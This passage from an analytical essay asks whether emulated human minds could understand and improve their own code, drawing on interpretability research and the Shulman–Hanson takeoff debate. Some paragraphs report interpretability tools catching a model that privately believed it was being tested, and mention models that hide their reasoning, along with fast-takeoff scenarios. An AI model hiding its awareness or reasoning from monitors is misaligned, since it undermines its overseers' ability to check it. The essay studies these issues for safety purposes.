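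On the faster path, engineers have to understand how a change affects a mind's values as well as its ability. If they understand only the effect on ability, their changes are no easier to verify than blind ones, and the slower path is safer because it leaves more time to notice a mistake.

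## Estimating how fast emulations could come to understand their own code

Engineers could make larger and safer changes to an emulated mind if they understood it. The third premise of the opacity argument is that this understanding would come slowly, even after emulations exist. Having code is different from understanding it, which weakens the common reply that an emulation could read its own code. The 2014 online post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* pointed out that anyone could buy a copy of their own genome for a few thousand dollars, but nobody had used one to become much more intelligent.

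Some readers of the post thought the comparison was unfair to software minds. DNA only directs a brain's growth, and anyone who edits it has to wait years for a child to grow up before seeing the result, while a programmer can often test a change in minutes. People can also read their genomes but can't rewrite their brains, while an emulation could probably both read and rewrite its own code.

These differences are real, but none of them amounts to understanding, because a brain scan doesn't explain what the parts do. Better measurement hasn't automatically produced explanations in genetics either. Biologists can now record which genes are active in individual cells, but according to *A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 review of that work, they often still lack a satisfying account of how the genes control one another.

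### What investigators could do with an emulated brain

Neuroscientists can record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a living human brain, usually while the person is being treated for epilepsy or another illness. In an emulation, they could record every modelled cell, or silence one type of neuron for a tenth of a second, without surgery or specially bred animals. They could also run the same saved state with and without an alteration, as in the trials of tweaks, and see how the alteration's effects spread from cell to cell.

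Exact repeats also reduce how much data investigators need to store. Saving one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses every millisecond would take 100 million gigabytes per second of brain activity. Investigators can instead save the starting state and the inputs, then later rerun the same second and record only the region they want to study.

An emulated neuroscientist would need the same instruments as anyone else to study her own synapses. But she could describe her thoughts while colleagues recorded every cell, and they could repeat the session with a copy of her that didn't know what she had said.

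One commenter on the 2014 post doubted that a mind could understand itself, arguing that understanding a system must take more complexity than the system's own thoughts contain. Another replied that someone can fully understand a procedure that is far too long to carry out. For example, a child can learn the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, even though a tower of 64 discs takes more than 18 quintillion moves. The reply works if the brain follows rules much shorter than a list of its synapses. If it doesn't, thousands of emulated specialists could still divide up the work of understanding the brain, as engineers do with an airliner that none of them understands completely.

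### Months per mouse and minutes per program

In his 2016 exchange with Hanson, Smigrodzki estimated that experiments on software have an advantage of four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, in time and cost over experiments on mice. Altering a mouse's genes, reading out the effects and preparing the next attempt takes a university laboratory six months to a couple of years, while changing a program and seeing the first results can take five minutes on an ordinary workstation. The difference in time alone is larger than his estimate, since six months contains more than 50,000 periods of five minutes. He expected neuroscience to progress slowly until researchers could load neural circuits into computers and experiment on them there.

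His five-minute trials tested AI programs, though, and an experiment on an emulated brain has other steps. Suppose a mouse study takes a year, with eight months to breed and prepare the animals, one month to train and test them, and three months for planning and analysis. Using emulated mice would cut the eight months to minutes. If the mice ran at normal speed, the other steps would take as long as before, so the study would take four months, a third of the original time. Running the mice 1,000 times faster would cut their month of training and testing to about 43 minutes, but planning and analysis would still take three months.

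To speed up the thinking, the scientists would have to be emulations too. If they and the mice all ran at 1,000 times normal speed, the whole study would take about three hours of clock time, a 3,000-fold speedup. To an outside observer, most of that speedup would come from fast hardware. The scientists would still experience four months, and nearly all the time they saved would come from avoiding the breeding and surgery.

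The advantage is much larger for brief events. Testing how a patch of cortex responds to a flash of light takes less than a second of brain activity, so researchers could test thousands of alterations in a morning. Studying how someone becomes a good chemist requires years of brain activity.

### A microprocessor with every transistor in view

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to find out what neuroscientists would learn from this kind of access. They chose a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had built something much like a small brain emulation by photographing the chip under a microscope, tracing the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and writing a simulation accurate enough to run old video games.

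Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which that game happened to need when it started and the others didn't, but a careless investigator might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

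They then looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found several with strong preferences, but none of those they examined had a direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions got some connections right, but it also showed communication between two parts that work independently and missed a real influence in one game. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they didn't explain how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what engineering students learn.

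The study is good evidence that complete data does not produce understanding by itself. A brain should also be harder to explain than this chip, which has only one type of transistor and no randomness. But Jonas and Kording tested the usual methods in a fairly simple way, and they recorded only the start of each game. They suggest that they would have learned more by disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one sum. Researchers studying an emulation could do something similar by running a small patch of cortex separately and feeding it signals of their choice.

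Jonas and Kording also point out that if someone guessed the right structure, it would be fairly easy to test. People may eventually guess how the brain works if it is simple, but otherwise guessing and testing may never succeed. Fast emulations could test far more guesses than living scientists, so the time they would need depends heavily on whether the brain is simple.

### A worm and a fly

In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Henry (2026) observes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that people still argue about what the wiring does and why. Henry distinguishes systems that nobody can look into from systems that people can look into but don't yet fully understand, and puts the worm in the second group.

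Researchers have studied the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans for forty years, but they have never had a working emulation. The worm's wiring diagram leaves out the strengths of the connections and the chemicals that spread between neurons not joined by a synapse. The most advanced simulation of the whole animal can crawl, but it can't learn because its synapses never change, and it doesn't copy any individual worm. The worm research therefore shows how hard it is to understand a brain from a wiring diagram, but the makers of an emulation would have more than a diagram to work from.

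Fruit fly researchers have got further by using a wiring diagram of the brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used one to simulate about 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches a threshold. They took nearly all the settings from earlier work and left one free, the strength per synapse. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring and in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths, so the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

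The team also tested the model on living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. A more informative result is that the model found ten of those 14. It was less reliable at identifying which neurons the behaviour needs. By the researchers' threshold, it identified three of the five types that earlier experiments had shown to be necessary.

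Shiu and colleagues trace some of the model's errors to what it leaves out. Its neurons fire only when something excites them, so a neuron that inhibits another has no effect if the other is already silent. The model also omits the slower chemical signals that some neurons use. A good emulation would have to include both spontaneous firing and these slower signals, so the errors come more from an incomplete copy than from opacity.

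In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the wiring among 64 cell types from the map, then used machine learning to adjust the cells' unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The method worked partly because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody could describe the function of most of the human prefrontal cortex as exactly, and such a description is much of what people studying an emulation would be trying to find.

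Later projects have done more to extend the simulated fly than to explain it. Neither Eon Systems' virtual fly nor the 2026 map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord explains in general how a fly decides what to do. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) says that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation, and suggests that neuroscience may need a new concept of understanding.

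Shiu and colleagues predicted what living flies would do by running a simulation, but predicting behavior this way is different from explaining it. The owners of an emulation can already run it with a tweak, but they learn only what that tweak does. To show that they understood the emulation, they would have to predict the result from a simpler account of how it works.

### Neural networks as the nearest test

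Trained neural networks are the closest existing equivalent to a fully inspectable emulated mind. Researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain how these networks produce their outputs, can read every weight, record all the internal activity, change any part and repeat a run exactly. Many of their experiments take minutes, so they already have the short trials that Smigrodzki described. Their progress therefore suggests what neuroscience might gain from such trials.

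Complete explanations have proved very hard to get. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center has been trying to explain in full. The largest that Hilton and his colleagues think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into explaining one with 432 parameters and failed. That network has 16 internal neurons and only finds the second-largest number in a list of ten.

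Hilton's standard is strict enough that someone could know a great deal about a network and still fall short of it. Researchers must estimate how well the network performs by reasoning from its structure, not just by trying it on examples. They then add up, in bits, any lucky coincidences the reasoning relies on and any of the network's success it leaves unexplained. They count the network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to produce it. For the 432-parameter network, Hilton thinks it would be easier to match the accuracy of random testing for the same amount of computing, but he would consider even that a major breakthrough.

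Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey also attributes the change to recent misbehaviour by AI models and their growing tendency to solve problems without writing down their reasoning, both of which make partial tools more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

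Some of the partial tools work. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. One network turns a snapshot of activity into a passage of English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the passage. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the passage has to carry information about the activity. Using the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

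A similar tool would be valuable for emulations, because a clever copy might guess that a test of its character was staged, but the tool would be harder to build. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both networks as copies of the model they want to explain, so the translator begins with the same internal language as its subject. Two copies of an emulated person would also share an internal language, but someone would have to find a way to feed one copy's brain activity into the other and get a sensible description back.

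Emulated researchers could also fool themselves. In 2009, scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions. The responses appeared because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Investigators who could run a million analyses a day would find many such false patterns. They could catch some by repeating each analysis on a scrambled copy of the brain, much as Shiu and colleagues shuffled the fly's connections.

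*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The field had come to believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and presents the view as a working hypothesis, attributes that belief to weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks. In one well-known image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99 to 100% of them do in a version with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data.

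testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises related evidence from Goodfire that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raises its prediction error by only 2.9%. An explanation of what the model is doing at a given moment might therefore need to cover only a small part of the network. The same writer expects some of this work to carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't check, because the companies don't publish their designs.

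If Cammarata is right, a system that looks impossible to understand may only require better tools, and the same could be true of brains. But the improvement in the image network came from redesigning and retraining it, which nobody can do to a person. It is also possible to understand each neuron in a network without being able to explain how billions of them produce a good decision.

### How much understanding an improver needs

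Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers write that they don't need near-complete understanding to have a significant impact. They mean an impact on safety, such as working out why a model did something harmful. Improving a mind takes more understanding. A doctor can recognise a fever without knowing how to make a healthy person healthier, and a tool that reveals what an emulation is thinking may not show how to make it think better.

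Anyone improving an emulation needs to know which changes will help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a small test of a similar skill. Researchers studied two features (patterns of activity that seem to stand for particular ideas) in a language model. Both seemed to represent the colour green. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second turned out to represent green as a code in computer graphics, and suppressing it changed the answer only when they asked for that code.

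Anthropic's researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing just one of the features would change the model's answer to a question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions of the features. When the researchers also gave it information about which later features each one influenced, it scored 0.355. They call the problem far from solved.

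Skill at that level would help a blind search only a little. Suppose one tweak among 1,000 is useful. Experimenters testing them one by one in random order would find it after about 500 tests on average. If they first ranked all 1,000 as well as Opus ranked its small groups, they would need about 355. Better understanding would reduce the testing much more. In the earlier example with ten useful tweaks among 1,000, researchers who could rule out nine-tenths of the useless ones while mistakenly discarding one useful one would have 108 left to screen. That would take about 52,000 copies instead of 480,000, though they would still find only tweaks that were on the list.

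Redesign requires more, but perhaps not a complete explanation. A commenter on the 2014 post observed that people who build racing engines may know little about the chemistry of fuel or lubricants. They need to know how the parts fit together and what each contributes. Engineers might likewise be able to redesign brain regions that exchange simple signals with their neighbours without fully understanding them. Jonas and Kording note that engineers are already trying to replace parts of sensory and memory systems with artificial ones. But to merge two copies that have diverged, engineers would have to know how each had stored its new memories, which are probably spread over a great many synapses.

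Partial understanding will therefore probably make tweaking more efficient well before it makes general redesign possible. It may help with safety even sooner. If neural networks are a guide, researchers will be able to detect some hidden thoughts in an altered copy before they can predict which alterations will make it smarter.

### Signs that understanding is close

Jonas and Kording discuss two practical standards for understanding a system: being able to repair it when it breaks, and being able to describe a part accurately enough that an artificial replacement would work. Interpretability researchers have tried something like the second with the sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rewrites a network's activity as a combination of simpler features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting the rewritten activity back into a language model at a single layer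 usually made the model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing, so the features left out much of what made the model good.

Observers could look for the following signs in research on emulations. The results so far come from simpler systems.

| Sign | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|
| Researchers predict what a change will do before anyone runs it | Opus scored 0.355 in Anthropic's ranking test, where guessing scores 0.5 |
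| They replace a region with software written from their theory, and the mind works as before | Bushnaq's estimate implies a heavy loss from replacing one layer's activity |
| They find a fault that someone else has hidden in a copy | AI agents using the text translations of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues beat other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model |
| Their explanation stops working on a scrambled brain | Shiu and colleagues' fly model passed this test for feeding |
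| An explanation based on one person also holds for another | Nobody has two emulations to compare |
| Full explanations of small systems become routine | Hilton's team managed 32 parameters but not 432 |

Predicting the effects of changes is the most useful of these signs, because improvers need that skill. Researchers should write down each prediction before the run, and choose changes unlike those they used to develop the theory. They should also compare their score with that of a rule that always predicts harm. If 99 changes in 100 are harmful, that rule is right 99% of the time but never finds a useful change.

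## Checking for growth that needs no improved emulated mind

Even if nobody improved an emulated mind, machine intelligence could still advance quickly. Programmers could make the emulator more efficient, so that the same hardware ran more emulated researchers, who could then improve its efficiency further. These researchers could also design an AI that surpasses them.

### Shulman's model of a cheaper emulator

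Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, considers a project that has just brought the cost of running a skilled emulation below a human wage. The project can then copy one of its own engineers instead of hiring a new one, and the copy already knows the design. From then on, research is limited by computing hardware rather than by a shortage of experts.

His model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing hardware the project has, which he treats as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. The project therefore runs *h* times *e* researchers at any moment, and each adds one researcher-year per year:

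d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

Even if the emulated minds never change, more knowledge makes the emulator more efficient, so it can run more researchers, who together add knowledge faster.

Shulman did not give a formula for *e*. A simple choice is to make it proportional to a power of total knowledge. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the stock of knowledge when emulations take over the research, count *s* from that moment, and write *x* = 1 + *s*/*s*<sub>0</sub> for knowledge as a multiple of its starting level. If *e* is proportional to *x*<sup>*b*</sup>, the equation becomes

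d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *k* is the number of emulated researchers at the start divided by *s*<sub>0</sub>. If 2,000 people took ten years to get this far, *s*<sub>0</sub> is 20,000 researcher-years, and a project with enough hardware for 20,000 emulated researchers has a *k* of 1 per year.

The exponent *b* measures how strongly research improves efficiency. Each doubling of knowledge multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*b*</sup>, and the results for different values of *b* soon diverge.

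| *b* | Gain in efficiency when knowledge doubles | Knowledge after three years (*k* = 1) | Researchers per unit of hardware after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 6.25 times the start | 2.5 times the start |
| 1 | 2 times | About 20 times | About 20 times |
| 2 | 4 times | Infinite after one year | Infinite after one year |

When *b* is 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When *b* is 1, efficiency doubles about every eight months. When *b* is 2, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after a year. Something the formula leaves out must therefore stop the growth before then.

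Shulman thought hardware would decide the outcome. He wrote that a project's software would improve explosively if the project had ten times the hardware it needed for steady growth. In the power-law version, extra hardware only makes the same progress happen faster. Ten times the hardware makes *k* ten times larger, so three years of progress take less than four months. If *b* is 1, the doubling time falls from eight months to 25 days, which might well look like an explosion to the rest of the world. If *b* is 0.5, efficiency still grows by a constant amount per year, but that amount is ten times larger. Extra hardware can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, so a forecast depends on *b*, which nobody has measured for emulators.

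### Where the savings stop

Every emulator needs some computing power to run a mind, so *e* has a ceiling. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues includes a detailed brain model that would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second to run at human speed. Hanson assumed 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second in his 1994 article. If the first emulation resembled the detailed model and Hanson's figure were the minimum, efficiency could rise at most about 14,000-fold. With *k* at 1, the project would reach that ceiling three days before the end of the first year if *b* were 2, after nine and a half years if *b* were 1, and after about 28,000 years if *b* were 0.5. Any further growth in the number of researchers would require more hardware.

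Shulman was replying to *Emulations Go Foom*, in which Hanson (2008) expected engineers to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily at first, then struggle to find more. In the model, *b* would start high and soon fall towards zero, so growth would be fast at first and then much slower.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubted even the burst. He accepted that engineers might emulate a whole bird without understanding it, but thought it a much stronger claim that they could also make the emulation thousands of times cheaper without that understanding. He added that anyone able to make emulated people a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane would also be able to upgrade them. Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary.

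Some large reductions in computation require no understanding of thought. A simple emulator might update every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives gets the same result, and a rough recent estimate is that this reduces computation by a factor of 10 to 50 in practice.

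This saves calculation but not memory. The emulator has to store the state of every synapse whether or not a signal arrives, which could take several petabytes, or millions of gigabytes. To reduce the memory needed, programmers would have to delete synapses or replace whole circuits with something smaller, and to do that they would need to know which details matter.

They might avoid the problem by training an ordinary neural network to reproduce a circuit's outputs, which would replace one opaque part with another that needs less computation. This should work best for behaviour that lasts a few seconds. To check that the substitute also learned and changed as the original would, they would have to run the full emulation for months or years of subjective time and compare the two. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weak against the first savings, which come from better programming, and stronger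 against later ones.

A cheaper emulator might not be fast. If the brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds, including any messages between processors that the next step needs. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so the machine would have to be compact. With current hardware, the limit may be about five times human speed. In Shulman's model, 1,000 researchers working for nine hours are equal to one working for a year, but they cannot replace that researcher if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

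### What the first emulation would cost

Shulman's loop begins only when an emulated engineer costs less than a human one. The economist James Miller expected that to take a long time. In Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008), a group with $300 million to spend on hardware rents off-peak computing power instead of buying a machine. This gives it a thousand hours on roughly $3 billion worth of hardware, enough to prove that an emulation works. The emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Years would then pass before emulations were cheap enough to dominate the economy, and everyone would know they were coming.

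Recent estimates also suggest that emulations would be expensive at first. By one rough calculation, running an emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies use, even if it saved computation by skipping idle synapses. At $2 per chip per hour, the middle of that range costs about $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much as a well-paid professional. Somebody would have to close that gap before emulated engineers could take over the work.

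By that time, human programmers would already have found many of the easy savings, since those savings would have brought the price down. The emulated engineers would therefore start with the harder problems and a lower *b*. Shulman replies that a few thousand people of mixed ability would still be making good progress when the price crossed the threshold, so millions of copies of the best of them should make much more. He is probably right that they would make more, but how much more depends on how much extra researchers speed up research.

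### Hanson's economic objections

Hanson thought Shulman's view of what an emulated researcher costs rested on "a basic economic confusion". If a project can rent out an emulation for $50 an hour, using it for research costs the project $50 an hour, even if running it costs only $10. Economists call the lost income an opportunity cost. A project that is good at making emulations becomes rich, but Hanson denied that this makes it better than other rich investors at finding the next improvement.

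Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage grows over time. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself saved so much, firms would join huge cooperatives to do it, whereas conglomerates usually do better when they break up. Shulman saw a different advantage in being the only project that knows how to make a cheap emulation. Such a project gets a much larger return on each dollar of research, and it might lose the secret if it started selling. Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman accepted this only where lenders can trust the courts, and added that creditors might be unable to collect from a firm that had succeeded in an intelligence explosion.

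Most of this exchange is about whether one project could get far ahead of the others. The opacity argument doesn't depend on that, since ten competing projects could together improve emulators just as fast as one. Opportunity cost still affects the total rate of improvement because it limits how much hardware anyone devotes to research, but that limit may be high. Suppose an industry runs a million emulations around the clock at $10 an hour each. A 10% saving is worth about $8.8 billion a year. If each emulation could be rented out for $50 an hour, assigning 10,000 of them to research for a year costs about $4.4 billion in lost rent. The saving would cover that cost within six months of being found, provided that the industry as a whole shares the cost or the discoverer can charge for the result.

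Hanson has a better objection in his later writing, where he argues that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In some cases where people have measured the effect, progress rises more like the square root of the number of researchers. If Shulman's *s* counts useful progress instead of hours worked, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*<sup>*b*/2</sup>

and growth accelerates without limit only if *b* is above 2, instead of above 1. With *b* at 2, efficiency no longer becomes infinite after a year. Knowledge grows 20-fold in three years and efficiency 400-fold. Ten times the hardware now makes progress only about three times faster. This is a large correction, yet a 400-fold gain in three years would still count as a fast takeoff by most people's standards if it gave the world 400 times as many expert researchers.

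Hanson also expected discoveries to leak, and found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. In Shulman's original model with *k* at 1, a one-year lead gives a 1.5-fold advantage in efficiency if *b* is 0.5. If *b* is 2, the leading project can reach the ceiling within that year, before a rival begins. Hanson's confidence that leaks would keep projects close together therefore depends on *b* being fairly low.

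### Emulated researchers and designed AI

Emulated researchers could also work on designed AI without having to understand their own brains. In the 2008 exchange, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours and then splitting into a million copies, each running 1,000 times faster than a human. He asked whether Hanson really could not build a superhuman AI within a month under those conditions. The copies would do more than 80 million researcher-years of work in that month. Hanson replied that his scenario had deliberately left out other kinds of machine intelligence.

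Salamon concludes that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design a general AI, emulated humans can design one faster, so a world that starts with emulations ends with designed AI unless something stops the research. This is the most direct objection to the opacity argument's conclusion because it holds even if every emulated mind stays exactly as it was scanned.

How much faster the emulations would be depends on what the research involves. Salamon points out that ordinary computers would seem slow to fast emulations. She counts this as a safety advantage because the emulations could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. But they would also have to wait for those computers. To a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed, a month-long training run would seem to last more than 80 years. Suppose a project needs four years of thinking at human speed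 and six years of training and testing. Fast emulations could do the thinking in a day and a half, but the project would still take six years unless they found more hardware or a method that needed less training.

Shulman asked about hand-coded AI, which programmers would write mostly by thinking. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from enormous training runs, so emulated researchers would probably speed up this kind of AI less than he supposed. The emulations would also compete with these systems for hardware.

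### Bostrom's second transition

Bostrom expects that if emulations come first, a second transition to designed AI may follow. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks this transition should be less explosive than if AI had come first, because the emulations facing the new AI would already be fast and numerous. He also thinks AI would be easier to control if its controllers were closer to it in ability. And the group leading in emulation technology might have a longer lead, so it could develop AI with less interference from rivals. In an extreme case Salamon gives, a project that is four years ahead of its nearest rival and whose emulations run 1,000 times faster than humans has 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

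These are reasons to expect a smaller gap between the new AI and its overseers, but they don't imply that humans would see a slow transition. If an AI took a year to go from human level to far above it, the change would be slow for emulations that lived a thousand years in that time, but it would still take only a year for humans.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that opacity would slow the self-improvement of emulations, but does not expect the later transition from emulations to designed AI to be slow. Like Sandberg, Eth attributes emulations' slow improvement to the brain's messiness, and adds that humanity could probably stop a dangerous emulation. Designed AI would not be limited by the brain's architecture, so it should have a higher upper limit and approach it faster. Eth therefore considers the second transition the main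 danger, and hopes that carefully chosen emulations would handle it better than biological humans.

That hope depends on who gets copied. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because the public would debate whom to scan and few people would want to upload someone much worse than themselves. If emulations became a cheap workforce, firms would choose whom to copy based on profit. Eth adopts the prediction in Hanson's book that such workers would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, but that their economy would be more competitive, which might tempt firms to treat safety as optional.

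### Hanson's ten doublings

Hanson accepts that designed AI would eventually follow emulations, but he expects the economy to double many times first. At the rates of progress he saw around the time of *The Age of Em*, designed AI would take perhaps three more centuries to reach human level. With the economy doubling every 15 years, that is 20 doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an emulation economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Since he expects typical emulations to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, they would experience at least ten subjective centuries in those ten months.

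The calculation assumes that AI research speeds up only as much as everything else. Hanson considers an objection that it would speed up far more. On this view, a million emulated researchers, each 100 times as productive as an average one and running a million times faster than a human, might do in a tenth of a second what would take today's researchers three centuries.

The most persuasive of his several replies is about cost. A million emulations at a million times human speed need at least as much hardware as a trillion at normal speed, and a trillion is more than 100 times the number of people alive. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. His reply about diminishing returns is weaker, because the objection assumes a speedup of 100 billion times. Even if progress grew only with the square root of that speedup, it would be about 316,000 times faster,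 enough to finish three centuries of work in a little over eight hours.

Hanson also doubts that studying emulated brains would even double the pace of AI research, because programmers learn little from other people's tangled object code. He points out that much of an emulation economy's growth would come from making more emulations, which requires no new ideas. If half the growth came from that, the ten doublings would become twenty.

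The three-century figure is the most open to doubt. Designed AI has come much further in the past decade than Hanson expected. By his own calculation, if only 15 years of work at the old pace remained when emulations arrived, the economy would double once, over a month, before designed AI caught up. If designed AI reaches human level first, which now looks likely, no doublings remain.

### How emulation research could feed neuromorphic AI

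Work on brain emulation might produce a rival technology, neuromorphic AI, before it produces an emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows some principles of the brain without copying any particular person. According to Eth, both technologies need hardware and neuroscience, but an emulation needs more detail while neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding. Neuromorphic engineers can fill a gap in their knowledge of the brain with their own algorithm if it works, whereas the makers of an emulation have to reproduce whatever the brain does there. Salamon similarly argues that the three main inputs to emulation (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI.

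Eth adds that emulation probably requires nanoscale probes that can record activity inside the synapses of a living brain, and that neuromorphic AI may not. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of dead tissue and laboratory experiments on neurons would be enough. If Eth is right, neuromorphic AI has a larger head start, because its builders can begin before such probes exist. Eth considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three kinds because it would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to align with human values, and would lack the compassion that an emulation inherits from the person scanned.

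Some opponents of emulation research have recently taken this further, arguing that anyone who can make a whole emulation must first be able to make partial ones, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over days or how a patch of cortex learns. AI companies could take these parts, enlarge them and train them long before anyone had copied enough of a brain to reproduce a humane person. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the emulation project's data would add to the problem, because training can make a model more capable without making it more human. On this view, research that gets most of the way to an emulation and then stalls is worse than no research.

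The most valuable part of an emulated brain may be its learning rule, which engineers would have written themselves and could use without copying anybody's memories. A company that cannot understand the brain should find other parts harder to use. The circuits that make a person kind, for example, are probably a much more tangled set of specialised cells, many of them below the cortex. If so, opacity would delay the transfer of human values more than the transfer of human learning ability.

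Critics of this argument say it lumps together very different kinds of research. A whole-brain wiring diagram would add little to what smaller studies can already find out about how a patch of cortex learns. It could do more to explain the brain's innate drives, which researchers now study a few groups of cells at a time, and that knowledge might help people build AI with better motives. Other critics say that AI companies hardly need help from neuroscience, and that access to every number inside today's AI systems has not given anyone a theory of intelligence. They would start with flies and mice, where a mistake should be less dangerous. The opponents answer that somebody else could enlarge and train the mouse model while its makers were still working on a human one.

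The opponents concede that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but they attribute this to how little of the brain anyone has been able to emulate. The history is therefore consistent with both views. A useful test would be whether a learning rule taken from detailed brain data outperformed the methods AI companies already use. If it did, the opponents would have a strong case, and the transition would involve neuromorphic AI before the slow self-improvement of emulations could matter.

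Investors are already paying for a search of this kind by funding brain research to build AI. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, describes a company that plans to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that may play a key role in processing information. Flourish will equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, which brain mappers use to trace wiring. Its goal is AI that uses far less power, not a copy of a person. By its own account, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. Deutscher reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years, but the investment doesn't show that the research will succeed.

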